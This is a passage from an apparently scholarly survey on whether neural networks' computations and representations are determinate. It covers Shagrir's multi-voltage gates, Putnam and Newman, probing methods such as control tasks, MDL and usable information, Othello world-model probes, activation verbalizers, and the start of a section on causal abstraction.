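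Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) gives a harder example, which Fresco and colleagues present in a simpler form. Suppose a gate responds differently to low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. If we group middle voltages with high ones and call both 1, the gate computes OR. If we group middle voltages with low ones and call both 0, it computes AND. This time no key translates one description into the other, because a record of the OR reading doesn't distinguish middle from high voltages, so nobody could work out the AND reading from it.

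### Meaning, surroundings and voltages

Shagrir uses such examples to argue that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent:

Premise 1: A physical system can implement several formal structures at the same time.

Premise 2: A computational theory of a system counts only the structure that underlies the task in question.

Premise 3: What singles out that structure is the content of the system's states, meaning what they represent.

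Conclusion: Content helps to determine what a system computes.

Shagrir's own device consists of two gates that each respond to three voltage levels. The gates compute AND and exclusive or when the levels are grouped one way, which together add two binary digits, but both compute OR when the levels are grouped another way. Shagrir says that if we use the device for addition, we treat it as computationally the same as any other device that adds in this way, even if the other device has no grouping that yields two OR gates. To support premise 2, he imagines two physically identical components. One computes depth in a visual system, and the other computes a property of sounds in the auditory system of some remote creatures. He thinks a theory of vision and a theory of hearing could rightly attribute different computations to them.

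Mark Sprevak used the simpler AND/OR gate to argue in 2010 that, to know what a gate computes, we need at least to know which voltage represents 1. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, agrees that the gate's logical function is indeterminate without this information, but denies that its computation is. He compares the gate with its mirror image, whose output is low only if both inputs are low. Either could serve as an AND gate in a suitable system, but if we put both in the same system, we can easily tell them apart by their voltages. Dewhurst takes the pattern of voltages to be the computation and regards AND and OR as ways we use it. He treats the three-level gate the same way, since the OR and AND readings each ignore a difference the gate responds to. Frances Egan argues similarly in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate's computation is fully determinate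 once we have specified how it behaves at different voltages.

This removes the ambiguity, but Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would no longer compute the same function, nor would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. Dewhurst admits that perhaps no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests either letting experts say which physical differences matter or accepting this consequence. He also separates computations from algorithms, so two devices that perform different computations can still run the same algorithm.

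If we train the same kind of network twice from different random weights, the activations will differ, and on Dewhurst's view so will the computations. We could still claim that both networks run the both-equalities algorithm. But that algorithm has variables with values such as "same" and "different", so we would again need a mapping and have to explain what makes it right. Dewhurst's voltages correspond to the network's bare arithmetic, and nobody disputes what that arithmetic is.

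Other proposals appeal to facts outside the gate, but not to what it represents. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account defines a computing system by how its parts process physical units called digits. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini concedes that Shagrir's device implements several computations and holds that the context determines which is most useful for an explanation. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, appeal where necessary to the system's function in its wider surroundings. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, argue that scientists can choose rationally between computational descriptions by the same means they use to confirm physical hypotheses.

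These philosophers agree about what a voltmeter would show but disagree about which facts belong to the computation, and the answer affects some interpretations of networks more than others. Suppose we train a network on photographs and then give an exact copy of it sound recordings, converted into the same grid format. Both networks have the same weights and do the same arithmetic. If a unit in the original detects the edges of objects, its counterpart in the copy presumably does not, because the copy receives no information about them. So which concept a unit represents may depend on the network's surroundings. This wouldn't make the interpretation user-relative, because the data each network receives doesn't depend on who interprets it.

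### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

In these examples we can still tell the gate's inputs from its output and check what its surroundings supply. Two older arguments concern how much we would know if we knew only how a set of unnamed things were related.

The first is Newman's objection to Russell, who had suggested that we know the structure of the physical world but not what has that structure. Suppose someone tells us that there are three objects on a table, and that some relation holds between the first and second and between the second and third, but between no other pair. If the objects are a cup, a key and a coin, we can list the pairs (cup, key) and (key, coin). In logic, such a list counts as a relation, and this one has the required structure. We could make such a list for any three objects, so we have learned only that there are three. If the person had said that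 the relation was "is directly to the left of", we would also have learned how the objects are arranged.

Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), concerns what words refer to. Suppose the cup is directly to the left of the key and the key is directly to the left of the coin. Now suppose we reinterpret the words so that "cup" refers to the key, "key" refers to the coin, and "coin" refers to the cup. "Directly to the left of" now refers to a relation that holds only between the key and the coin and between the coin and the cup. The sentence "The cup is directly to the left of the key" is still true, because it now attributes the new relation to the key and the coin. "The coin is directly to the left of the cup" is still false. Every other sentence about the arrangement also keeps its truth value. Putnam concluded that settling which sentences are true, even in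 every possible situation, doesn't determine what words refer to.

Both arguments rely on our freedom to choose a relation that gives the desired result. One response is to restrict the choice, for example to what David Lewis called natural properties.

We can apply these arguments to a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has ten output units, one for each digit, and the unit with the highest activation gives the answer. Suppose we shuffle the units in every layer, keeping each unit's connections, and erase all the names. If we still know which input unit receives which pixel, we can easily work out which output unit stands for which digit. For example, we can show the network a picture of a 7 and see which output unit has the highest activation.

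If the input units are unlabeled too, we have only the weighted connections between units. These are still informative despite Newman's objection, because the weights are a particular relation among the units, and two networks with the same number of units will normally have different weights. The objection would undermine the claim that the output units represent the digits because their relations match *some* relation among the digits, since any ten things, such as ten composers, also stand in some relation with that structure.

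Putnam's argument also implies that each of the 3,628,800 ways of assigning the ten digits to the ten output units fits the weights equally well, if we can choose a new relation among the digits each time. It doesn't show that they fit equally well when the relation is specified in advance. For example, if we require that digits with similar shapes belong to units with similar weights, most assignments will probably fit badly. Whether a single assignment fits best then depends on how symmetrical the network is. If we could exchange two output units without changing any of the relations we consider, we couldn't use those relations to tell the units apart.

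### An attempt to recover digits from connections

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested how much the connections of real networks reveal. The networks learned to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Each had 784 input units (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 units each, and ten output units. Lässig trained 1,000 networks in the standard way and 1,000 with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, in this case 20 percent of the hidden ones. Another 1,000 networks with random weights served as a baseline.

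Lässig tried to identify which digit each output unit stood for using only the weights leading into the ten output units. For each pair of units, he calculated the cosine similarity of their weights, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of weights point in the same direction. This gave a ten-by-ten table for each network. He averaged the tables of five networks whose output units had known digits to make a reference table. Then, for each of ten test networks with shuffled output units, he tried all 3,628,800 ways of assigning the digits to the units and chose the one that brought the network's table closest to the reference. He also trained a separate network on 800 labelled networks to predict a unit's digit from the similarities, and tested it on 200 others.

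For the input units, he trained a decoder on the similarities between their outgoing weights. The decoder had to predict only each unit's distance from the centre of the image, not its exact position. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Training of the networks | Digit, by comparison with reference | Digit, by learned decoder | Distance from centre ($R^2$) |
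|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | 75% | 0.695 |
| Standard | 38% | 25% | 0.844 |
| None | 12% | 10% | −0.008 |

Guessing the digit would be right 10 percent of the time. The two groups of trained networks recognized handwritten digits about equally well, so task performance doesn't explain the difference between 100 and 38 percent. In the standard network that Lässig examined more closely, the correct assignment fitted the reference only slightly better than many incorrect ones, while in the dropout network it was clearly the best. He suggests that dropout makes units for similar digits rely on shared features, which makes each digit's relations to the others more distinctive.

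Further tests support the idea that the pattern as a whole carries the information. The learned decoder did much worse when it received only the similarities between the unit in question and the other nine. Comparison with the reference also worked well between networks with different hidden layers. When Lässig used only two output units, accuracy necessarily fell to chance, 50 percent, because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, so swapping the units changes nothing.

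The "position" measured for input units is only distance from the centre, so even a perfect score wouldn't distinguish between the four corner pixels. Some of the decoder's success may also come from the blank margins of MNIST images. If blank pixels enter the network as zeros, the weights leading out of them receive no training signal and stay random, so a decoder could recognize many of the outer pixels by their untrained weights.

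The method needed other networks whose output units already had names, although the paper's abstract describes it as finding what the units represent "from relational structure alone". If somebody had swapped the labels 3 and 8 on all five reference networks, the method would have labelled every 3-unit as 8 and every 8-unit as 3, and nothing in the weights of the test networks would have revealed the mistake. So the experiment shows that we can reliably carry names over from one dropout-trained network to another. This is a substantial finding, because the transfer would fail if the networks organized the digits differently or if their similarities were too symmetrical.

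Lässig considers the objection that his methods are external decoders. He replies that they discover structure already in the networks, whereas a file format such as JPEG is an arbitrary convention, and he cites their success across architectures. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the decoder produced the pattern, but it doesn't explain where the names came from.

He defines the ambiguity of a representation as the conditional entropy $H(I \mid R)$, which measures how uncertain the interpretation $I$ is once we know the representation $R$. It would be about 3.3 bits if ten digits were equally likely and zero if only one were possible. He acknowledges that the experiment instead measures $H(I \mid R, C)$, where $C$ is the context, including the dataset and what we are trying to decode. In effect, $C$ also includes the labelled networks.

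Lässig thinks this limitation is practical, because a decoder trained on many kinds of networks might infer the context from the weights. In one test, a decoder could tell with 99.8 percent accuracy whether a dropout-trained network had learned MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. But it only had to choose between two known datasets, and it too learned from labelled examples. A researcher could avoid using labelled networks by comparing the output units with the shapes of the digits. This would be a stronger test, though the researcher would still have to decide that similarity of shape was the relation to match.

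### Labels, partitions and grain

So far we have assumed that the network has activations and that the gate has high and low voltages. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that even this requires an observer. On his view, matter contains only continuous physical processes, and computation is a way of describing them. That description requires somebody, whom he calls the mapmaker, to sort physical states into a finite set of symbols.

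Lerchner accepts that a physical system can settle into stable states by itself, as a transistor does when it holds 5 volts. But he argues that the system can't assign these states to a predefined alphabet such as 0 and 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker has decided that both voltages count as the same symbol. In his example, a device steps through a series of stable voltages, which we could read as a melody, as the same melody played backwards, or as a stream of stock prices. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings. He directs this argument against Piccinini's view that a system's functional organization is enough to define its digits. He also applies it to neural networks, and says that anyone who identifies a physical state as a "hidden state" has already assigned it to an alphabet.

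Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that Lerchner treats several different choices as one. They agree that labels such as "melody" and "stock prices" depend on an observer. But before we can investigate a system, we must also choose a partition, which means deciding where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. The next question is the grain, or how finely to distinguish the system's states.

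Ma and Kanai argue that a label can't be wrong about how the system works, because changing it leaves every prediction the same. But a partition may predict effects that don't occur when we intervene, and then it is wrong. The melody example uses only one series of voltages, so it has the same weakness as Putnam's argument about the rock. Engineers choose which voltages in a transistor to call "high", but given that choice, whether a high voltage opens the next gate is a fact about the device. Ma and Kanai think that once we have chosen a partition and a criterion, the system's responses to interventions can determine the grain.

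Lerchner's argument seems to matter less for interpreting networks than for his general claim about computation. Chip designers have already decided which voltages count as 0 and 1, and programmers have decided how strings of these digits represent numbers. Even if those decisions make computation depend on observers, researchers all start from the same activations because of them. Researchers disagree later, when they decide whether a variable corresponds to whole units or to directions in activation space, and which activation vectors count as the same value.

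These are choices of partition, and Ma and Kanai have shown that such a choice can be wrong, but not that only one can be right. In the three-level gate, the AND reading groups low and middle voltages together, so it predicts that replacing a low input with a middle one won't make the output high. The OR reading groups middle and high voltages together, so it predicts that replacing a middle input with a high one won't make the output low. Both predictions are correct, as are all the others that follow from the two readings.

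Ma and Kanai mention Erik Hoel's effective information as one criterion for choosing the grain. For a gate, this is the number of bits of information that the output gives about the inputs when every combination of input values is equally likely. With three levels, one of the nine combinations produces a low output, one a high output and seven a middle output, which comes to about 0.99 bits. With two levels, one of the four combinations produces a different output from the other three, which comes to about 0.81 bits whether we read the gate as AND or as OR. Effective information is therefore higher for the three-level description, which is also the one that Dewhurst and Egan would give, but it can't be used to choose between AND and OR.

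Determining whether the device adds numbers would still require choosing between the two-level readings. Shagrir anticipated the reply that the three-level description is deeper, and answered that this doesn't affect which structure underlies the task.

Ma and Kanai don't claim that a system contains a principle for choosing its own partition, and they accept that different criteria can select different grains in the same system. In a neural network, a mapping from activations to the variables of an algorithm is a partition in their sense. Interventions can rule out a mapping that makes false predictions, but if two incompatible mappings both make only true predictions, Ma and Kanai's account offers no general way to choose between them.

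## Whether a concept lies in the activations or in the decoder

A decoder is itself a trained model, so when it predicts a concept from a network's activations, it may have computed part of that concept itself. Researchers nevertheless usually conclude from the decoder's success that the concept was in the activations.

### How researchers train and score a decoder

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained decoders to predict an English word's part of speech from that word's vector alone. The vectors came from ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on the rest of the sentence. Each word had one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or plural noun. Training changed the decoder's weights but not ELMo's. Hewitt and Liang trained each decoder on about 40,000 sentences, then counted how many words it tagged correctly in sentences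 it had not seen.

They compared two main types of decoder. The linear decoder computed a weighted sum of the activations for each tag and picked the tag with the highest sum. The non-linear decoder was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. The linear decoder was right 97.2 percent of the time and the non-linear one 97.3 percent.

These scores are not enough to show that ELMo encodes parts of speech. If a vector preserves the whole input, a strong enough decoder with enough training data can extract anything computable from the input. For example, a decoder trained on the pixels of photographs can learn to recognize cats, but that doesn't mean the camera recognizes them.

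### Why the information was there all along

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave this objection a mathematical form. They took the aim of training a decoder to be to estimate the mutual information between the concept $T$ and the activations $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is our uncertainty about the concept, in bits, before we see the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No computation on $R$ can add information about $T$. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory.

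In the small hand-built network for hierarchical equality, for example, suppose we choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ by tossing two fair coins, and let $T$ be whether they match. Then $H(T)$ is 1 bit. The inputs determine $T$, so they already contain 1 bit of information about it. The first two units of the first layer also contain 1 bit, since they are both 0 exactly when the inputs match. By this measure, the comparison adds no information about $T$. It also reduces the information about $x_1$ from 1 bit to half a bit, because when both units are 0 we can no longer tell whether $x_1$ was 0 or 1.

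Larger networks may not lose anything. Pimentel and colleagues considered BERT, another language model, and assumed that it never produces the same vector for a word in two different contexts. They call this assumption mild, because there are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences. If it holds, we can in principle work back from BERT's vectors to the sentence $S$. Neither step can add information about $T$, so neither can have removed any, and

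$$I(T;S) = I(T;\text{BERT}(S)).$$

BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself does. This doesn't depend on what BERT learned, so it is equally true of a network with random weights, as long as different inputs still produce different activations. The vectors correspond to the notebook in Chalmers's argument.

Pimentel and colleagues thought it a mistake to ask whether the activations encode the grammar or the decoder has learned the task, because there is no difference in terms of mutual information. They recommended using the best decoder available. But they also concluded that a perfect decoder would teach us about language and nothing about the network.

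Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real decoders are imperfect. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. The decoder reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT's vectors and to 0.39 bits with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's advantage was thus 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the original uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT did 0.13 bits worse than fastText. Under the same assumption, BERT's vector cannot actually contain less information about the tag, because we could compute the fastText vector from it. The experiment measured how much a particular kind of decoder could learn from a limited amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers study this ease of extraction directly, but did not define it.

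### Random tags, message lengths and limited decoders

Hewitt and Liang tried to measure the decoder's contribution with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed fixed across occurrences, and trained the same kind of decoder to predict these tags. Random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the decoder has to learn them word by word. The decoder's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

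| Decoder | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear decoder could learn almost any tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a decoder of this size was slightly more accurate with random answers (93.0 percent) than with real ones (92.3 percent). Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. The linear decoder was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

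Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalizes decoders for memorizing, which is part of knowing a language. The decoder in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random tags. This doubt seems right, because each word has one random tag, so activations that identify the word also determine its tag.

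Researchers have nevertheless kept using control tasks. Barez and colleagues still present them as a baseline for decoders, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied Hewitt and Liang's version almost unchanged. Others have adapted the idea to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained decoders on activation vectors from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to predict whether patching in each vector would succeed. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a decoder could score well just by recognizing the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 decoders in the main comparison did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Position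 therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the control doesn't rule out other shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring effort as well as accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. She can use a decoder to compress them, but Bob needs the decoder too, so the bits needed to send it count toward the length of the message. A decoder that has to memorize thousands of words takes many bits to send.

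In one version, Alice sends the decoder's weights explicitly. In the other, she sends a small first batch of tags uncompressed. Alice and Bob both train the same decoder on this batch, and she uses it to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If there are $K$ possible tags and the batches end at the tags numbered $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the length of the message is

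$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{batch } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the decoder trained on the first $t_i$ tags gives to the correct tags in the next batch, given their activations. The message is short if the decoder learns quickly.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a non-linear decoder that had two hidden layers. These are their results for the version in which Alice sends the weights, with layer 0 containing ELMo's word vectors before it has taken the context into account:

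| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On layer 0, the decoder predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags took many more bits to send. Voita and Titov tried ten decoder settings on that layer. The real tags took fewer bits in all ten, although the decoder was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them.

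This is a clearly better measure than accuracy, but the length of a message depends on what Alice and Bob have agreed beforehand. They must agree on a type of decoder and on either a training procedure or a prior distribution over its weights. If they had agreed to start from a decoder that already contained the table of random tags, the random tags would have taken almost no bits to send. Nobody would choose that starting point for studying grammar. But the ten settings were all small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, so the fact that results were stable across them doesn't show that a very different kind of decoder would give similar results.

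Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the dependence on the decoder part of the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of decoders we allow. The uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is then the lowest average loss that any decoder in this set can achieve,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

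and the usable information is the improvement over the best decoder that doesn't see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If the set of allowed decoders $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, computation on the data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which in principle contain all the information in the original text. Someone who cannot break the code can use almost none of that information until a program decrypts the messages.

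The two coins are another example of this. Suppose $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear decoders that turn a weighted sum into a probability. From $x_1$ and $x_2$, the best such decoder gives a probability of 50 percent on every input, so the usable information about whether they match is 0 bits. From the first two units of the network, it is 1 bit, because their sum is 0 when the inputs match and 1 when they don't. Usable information therefore reflects the network's comparison of the inputs, while mutual information does not. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) has since applied usable information to comparisons between networks, and points out that a highly non-linear encoding may contain a lot of information but little that is usable.

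*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative" generalization of ordinary information, but once we have specified the decoders, anyone who measures it correctly gets the same answer. It would be user-relative only if nothing about the network made one set of decoders the right one. The obvious candidate is the set of computations that the next layer can perform. A linear decoder computes weighted sums, as the units of a simple network do, so it can use roughly what a single unit can use in one step. This is a reason to care about linear decoders that doesn't depend on the researcher's taste. But two layers later the network can have performed a non-linear computation on the same activations, so someone still has to choose which part of the network determines the set of decoders.

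### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The choice of decoder made a practical difference in research on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and opposing discs trapped between a new disc and another of its colour change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network of the type used for language models on 20 million random games. The network received only lists of moves such as "D3, E3", without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. After training, only 0.01 percent of its top choices were illegal, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. When they trained a network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so it can't have simply memorized games.

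They then trained decoders to tell from a layer's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear decoders had an error rate of 20.4 percent at best, not much better than the 26.7 percent they achieved on a network with random weights. A non-linear decoder got the error rate down to 1.7 percent, but on the random network it still made errors on at least 25.4 percent of squares. This shows that the decoder couldn't work out the board by itself from whatever traces of the moves an untrained network preserves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board internally, but non-linearly.

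Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their decoder had to tell whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). They found the following accuracies at the best layer for each decoder:

| Decoder | Labels | Accuracy |
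|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The first figure is somewhat lower than the 79.6 percent accuracy of the best linear decoder in the original paper. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained almost the same accuracies with the new labels as Nanda and colleagues, from 90.8 percent in the first layer to 99.5 percent in the last.

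The difference between the two sets of labels has the same structure as the example with two coins. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is theirs and White is to move. To find the colour, a decoder has to compare whether the disc is mine or theirs with whose turn it is. A linear decoder can't do this, but a non-linear one can, so it presumably computed the colour itself. A linear decoder trained only on positions where Black is to move should find black and white easily, because they would then mean the same as mine and theirs.

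Nanda and colleagues have evidence, independent of any decoder, that the network itself uses the categories "mine" and "theirs". Some parts of the network attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, and they alternate from turn to turn. The categories also suit the task. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that tracks "mine" and "theirs" needs to learn them only once.

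Editing the activations gives a less decisive answer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used their non-linear decoder to change a disc's colour in the activations, and found that the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector. On average, the predicted moves contained 0.12 errors with the first method and 0.10 with the second, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Both methods work because turning a black disc white at a given moment is the same change as turning "mine" into "theirs", or the reverse. The newer reading is favoured because one vector for "mine" works for both players, whereas in terms of colour the same vector would mean "black" on one turn and "white" on the next.

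The activations determine each disc's colour, and a decoder that also takes into account whose turn it is can recover that colour. The evidence therefore does not show that the older reading was false, but it does count against the more specific claim that the network represents black and white in fixed directions.

Nanda and colleagues were cautious about calling either set of labels natural. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may be "in the eye of the beholder". In that example, squaring or taking the square root converts one description into the other, so they conflict no more than Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In Othello, however,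 the conversion also requires knowing whose turn it is, and the two readings differ on what stays constant from one turn to the next.

A later study, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), tested whether the network contains a second copy of the board. The study trained a linear decoder that was 99.4 percent accurate, removed from the activations the two directions it used for each square, and trained a new decoder. The new decoder was 33 percent accurate, no better than chance, and the paper concluded that the representation of the board is unique. This is good evidence that the layer tested contains no other *linear* copy, but the test could not have found a non-linear one.

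*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found more structure within the linear reading. Nanda and colleagues' decoder treats the directions for "mine on C4" and "mine on D4" as unrelated, whereas the 2026 paper's decoder builds them from separate representations of squares and colours. The two decoders describe the same activations differently but don't contradict each other.

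The board also explains only part of how the network chooses its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in a layer before the first one where their decoder could read the complete board correctly. They suggest it may use simpler methods when few empty squares remain.

### When readable information counts as a representation

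Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property only if they contain information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

The Othello network is a fairly good candidate. The decoders show that its activations contain information about the board, and the edits show that this information affects its moves. The edits also produce something like misrepresentation, since the altered activations no longer match the real board and the network predicts moves that fit the altered board. When a decoder is wrong about a position and the activations haven't been edited, it is harder to tell whether the network has misrepresented the board or the decoder has misread the network. We would have to check whether the network's moves fit the real board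 or the decoded one.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's first two but rejects the third, that misrepresentation must be possible. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation failure. The paper replies that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for representation shouldn't require that misrepresentation be possible. It also favors a general account that isn't relative to a task.

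However, one reason to keep the third condition is that it distinguishes a record of the comparison from the inputs being compared, which mutual information can't do. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contain information about whether they match, and the network uses it, so they meet the first two conditions if these are read literally. But they can't misrepresent whether they match, whereas a unit in a later layer can, for instance if a researcher sets it to the wrong value.

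*Use and usability* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a survey of how several disciplines use the word "representation". If we count all the information that any decoder could extract as represented, misrepresentation is impossible, but it becomes possible once we specify a task or a usable format. For example, if we allow only linear decoders, even the best one will make mistakes, which we may regard as misrepresentations. The paper also questions whether decodable information is a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

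Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, take almost the opposite view. They define representation by what a procedure can recover from the activations. If $h$ is a vector of activations and $\pi$ is a procedure for reading it, then

$$h \text{ represents } s \iff s = \pi(h).$$

They want to allow for dreams and illusions, in which a brain state represents something other than its cause. Suppose a person sees a rope and reports a snake. If $\pi$ is the person's report, the brain state represents a snake, which is a misrepresentation because the true answer is a rope. To exclude trivial cases, they speak of misrepresentation only if the procedure gives at least two different correct answers on other occasions.

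They added noise to a network's activations and then searched for the input whose activations came closest to the noisy ones. For VGG19, an image classifier, the search recovered the original images almost exactly from the lower and middle layers, even when the noise had moved the activations a correlation distance of 0.7 from their original values (0 means perfect correlation and 1 means none). By their definition, all these noisy vectors represent the original image, although the network may never produce them from any real image.

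This is a useful measure of how robustly a network preserves its input, but as a definition of representation it allows any decoding procedure $\pi$, even if the system does not use what $\pi$ recovers. If $\pi$ compares two numbers, a layer that merely copies them counts as representing whether they match. Two researchers with different procedures can attribute different contents to the same vector, and both will be right by definition. In the snake example, the person's own report gives a reason to choose one procedure. But the definition also allows a decoder that a researcher has trained on brain activity, and then the content depends on which decoder the researcher uses, unless we add a condition like Harding's second condition.

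### Decoders that answer in words

Some recent decoders are themselves language models. A researcher takes activations from a target model, inserts them into a second model called the verbalizer, and asks it a question about them in ordinary English. The verbalizer has learned a great deal about the world from its own training, so it could answer correctly without using information from the activations.

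*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests two such methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation vector into a copy of the target model that has had no further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for the whole text into a model trained to answer questions about activations. Earlier studies had evaluated the methods with factual questions. For example, the target model reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency.

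Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that received the original text and no activations. With Llama 3.1, this text-only model was right 64 percent of the time on average, the same as LIT and well above the 38 percent of Patchscopes. With Ministral, it beat both. When they trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had Llama answer from the reconstruction alone, the average was again 64 percent. As with other strong decoders, the verbalizers could have answered these questions by recovering the input and relying on what they had learned from training on a large part of the internet, so their success did not show what the target model had added.

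To separate the two sources of knowledge, they trained target models on biographies of invented people. In the strictest version, attributes such as the people's favourite foods and sports were also invented, so the verbalizer couldn't have learned them in its own training. The target models learned these facts, but both methods scored zero on all six types of question. The facts may still have been in the activations, since a verbalizer is unlikely to produce the name of a food it has never encountered. In another version, the researchers shuffled real attributes among the people, so that names no longer predicted the answers. When the verbalizer was given activations from a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes, which it could guess from the names, better than they matched what the target had learned.

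The most telling test reversed the roles, so that the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target model had not. A faithful verbalizer should then have scored zero. Instead, LIT gave the invented answer in 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the question, and Patchscopes in 24 to 50 percent. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because there were few possible answers and Patchscopes gets several attempts at each question. But whether the answers came from guessing or from the verbalizer's own training, they contained facts about these people that the target model had never learned.

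The experiments used models with about eight billion parameters and mostly factual questions, so they don't show that every verbalizer fails in this way. But before relying on a verbalizer, an auditor would need to check whether its report changes when it receives the activations instead of only the model's input. If the report stays the same, the auditor has learned nothing about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest a better test, using questions that the two models answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it may be reading them.

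## The proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

A decoder only reads a network's activations, so it can succeed by using information that the network never uses. Many researchers therefore test an interpretation by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. If the network responds to every change as the algorithm would, they conclude that it runs the algorithm. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. But Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that a network can pass the test for every algorithm that solves its task, provided we put no limit on the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables.

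### When a network and an algorithm match

The test compares two causal models. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. In a network, the variables are the activations, and the mechanisms are the weighted sums and the functions applied to them. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.

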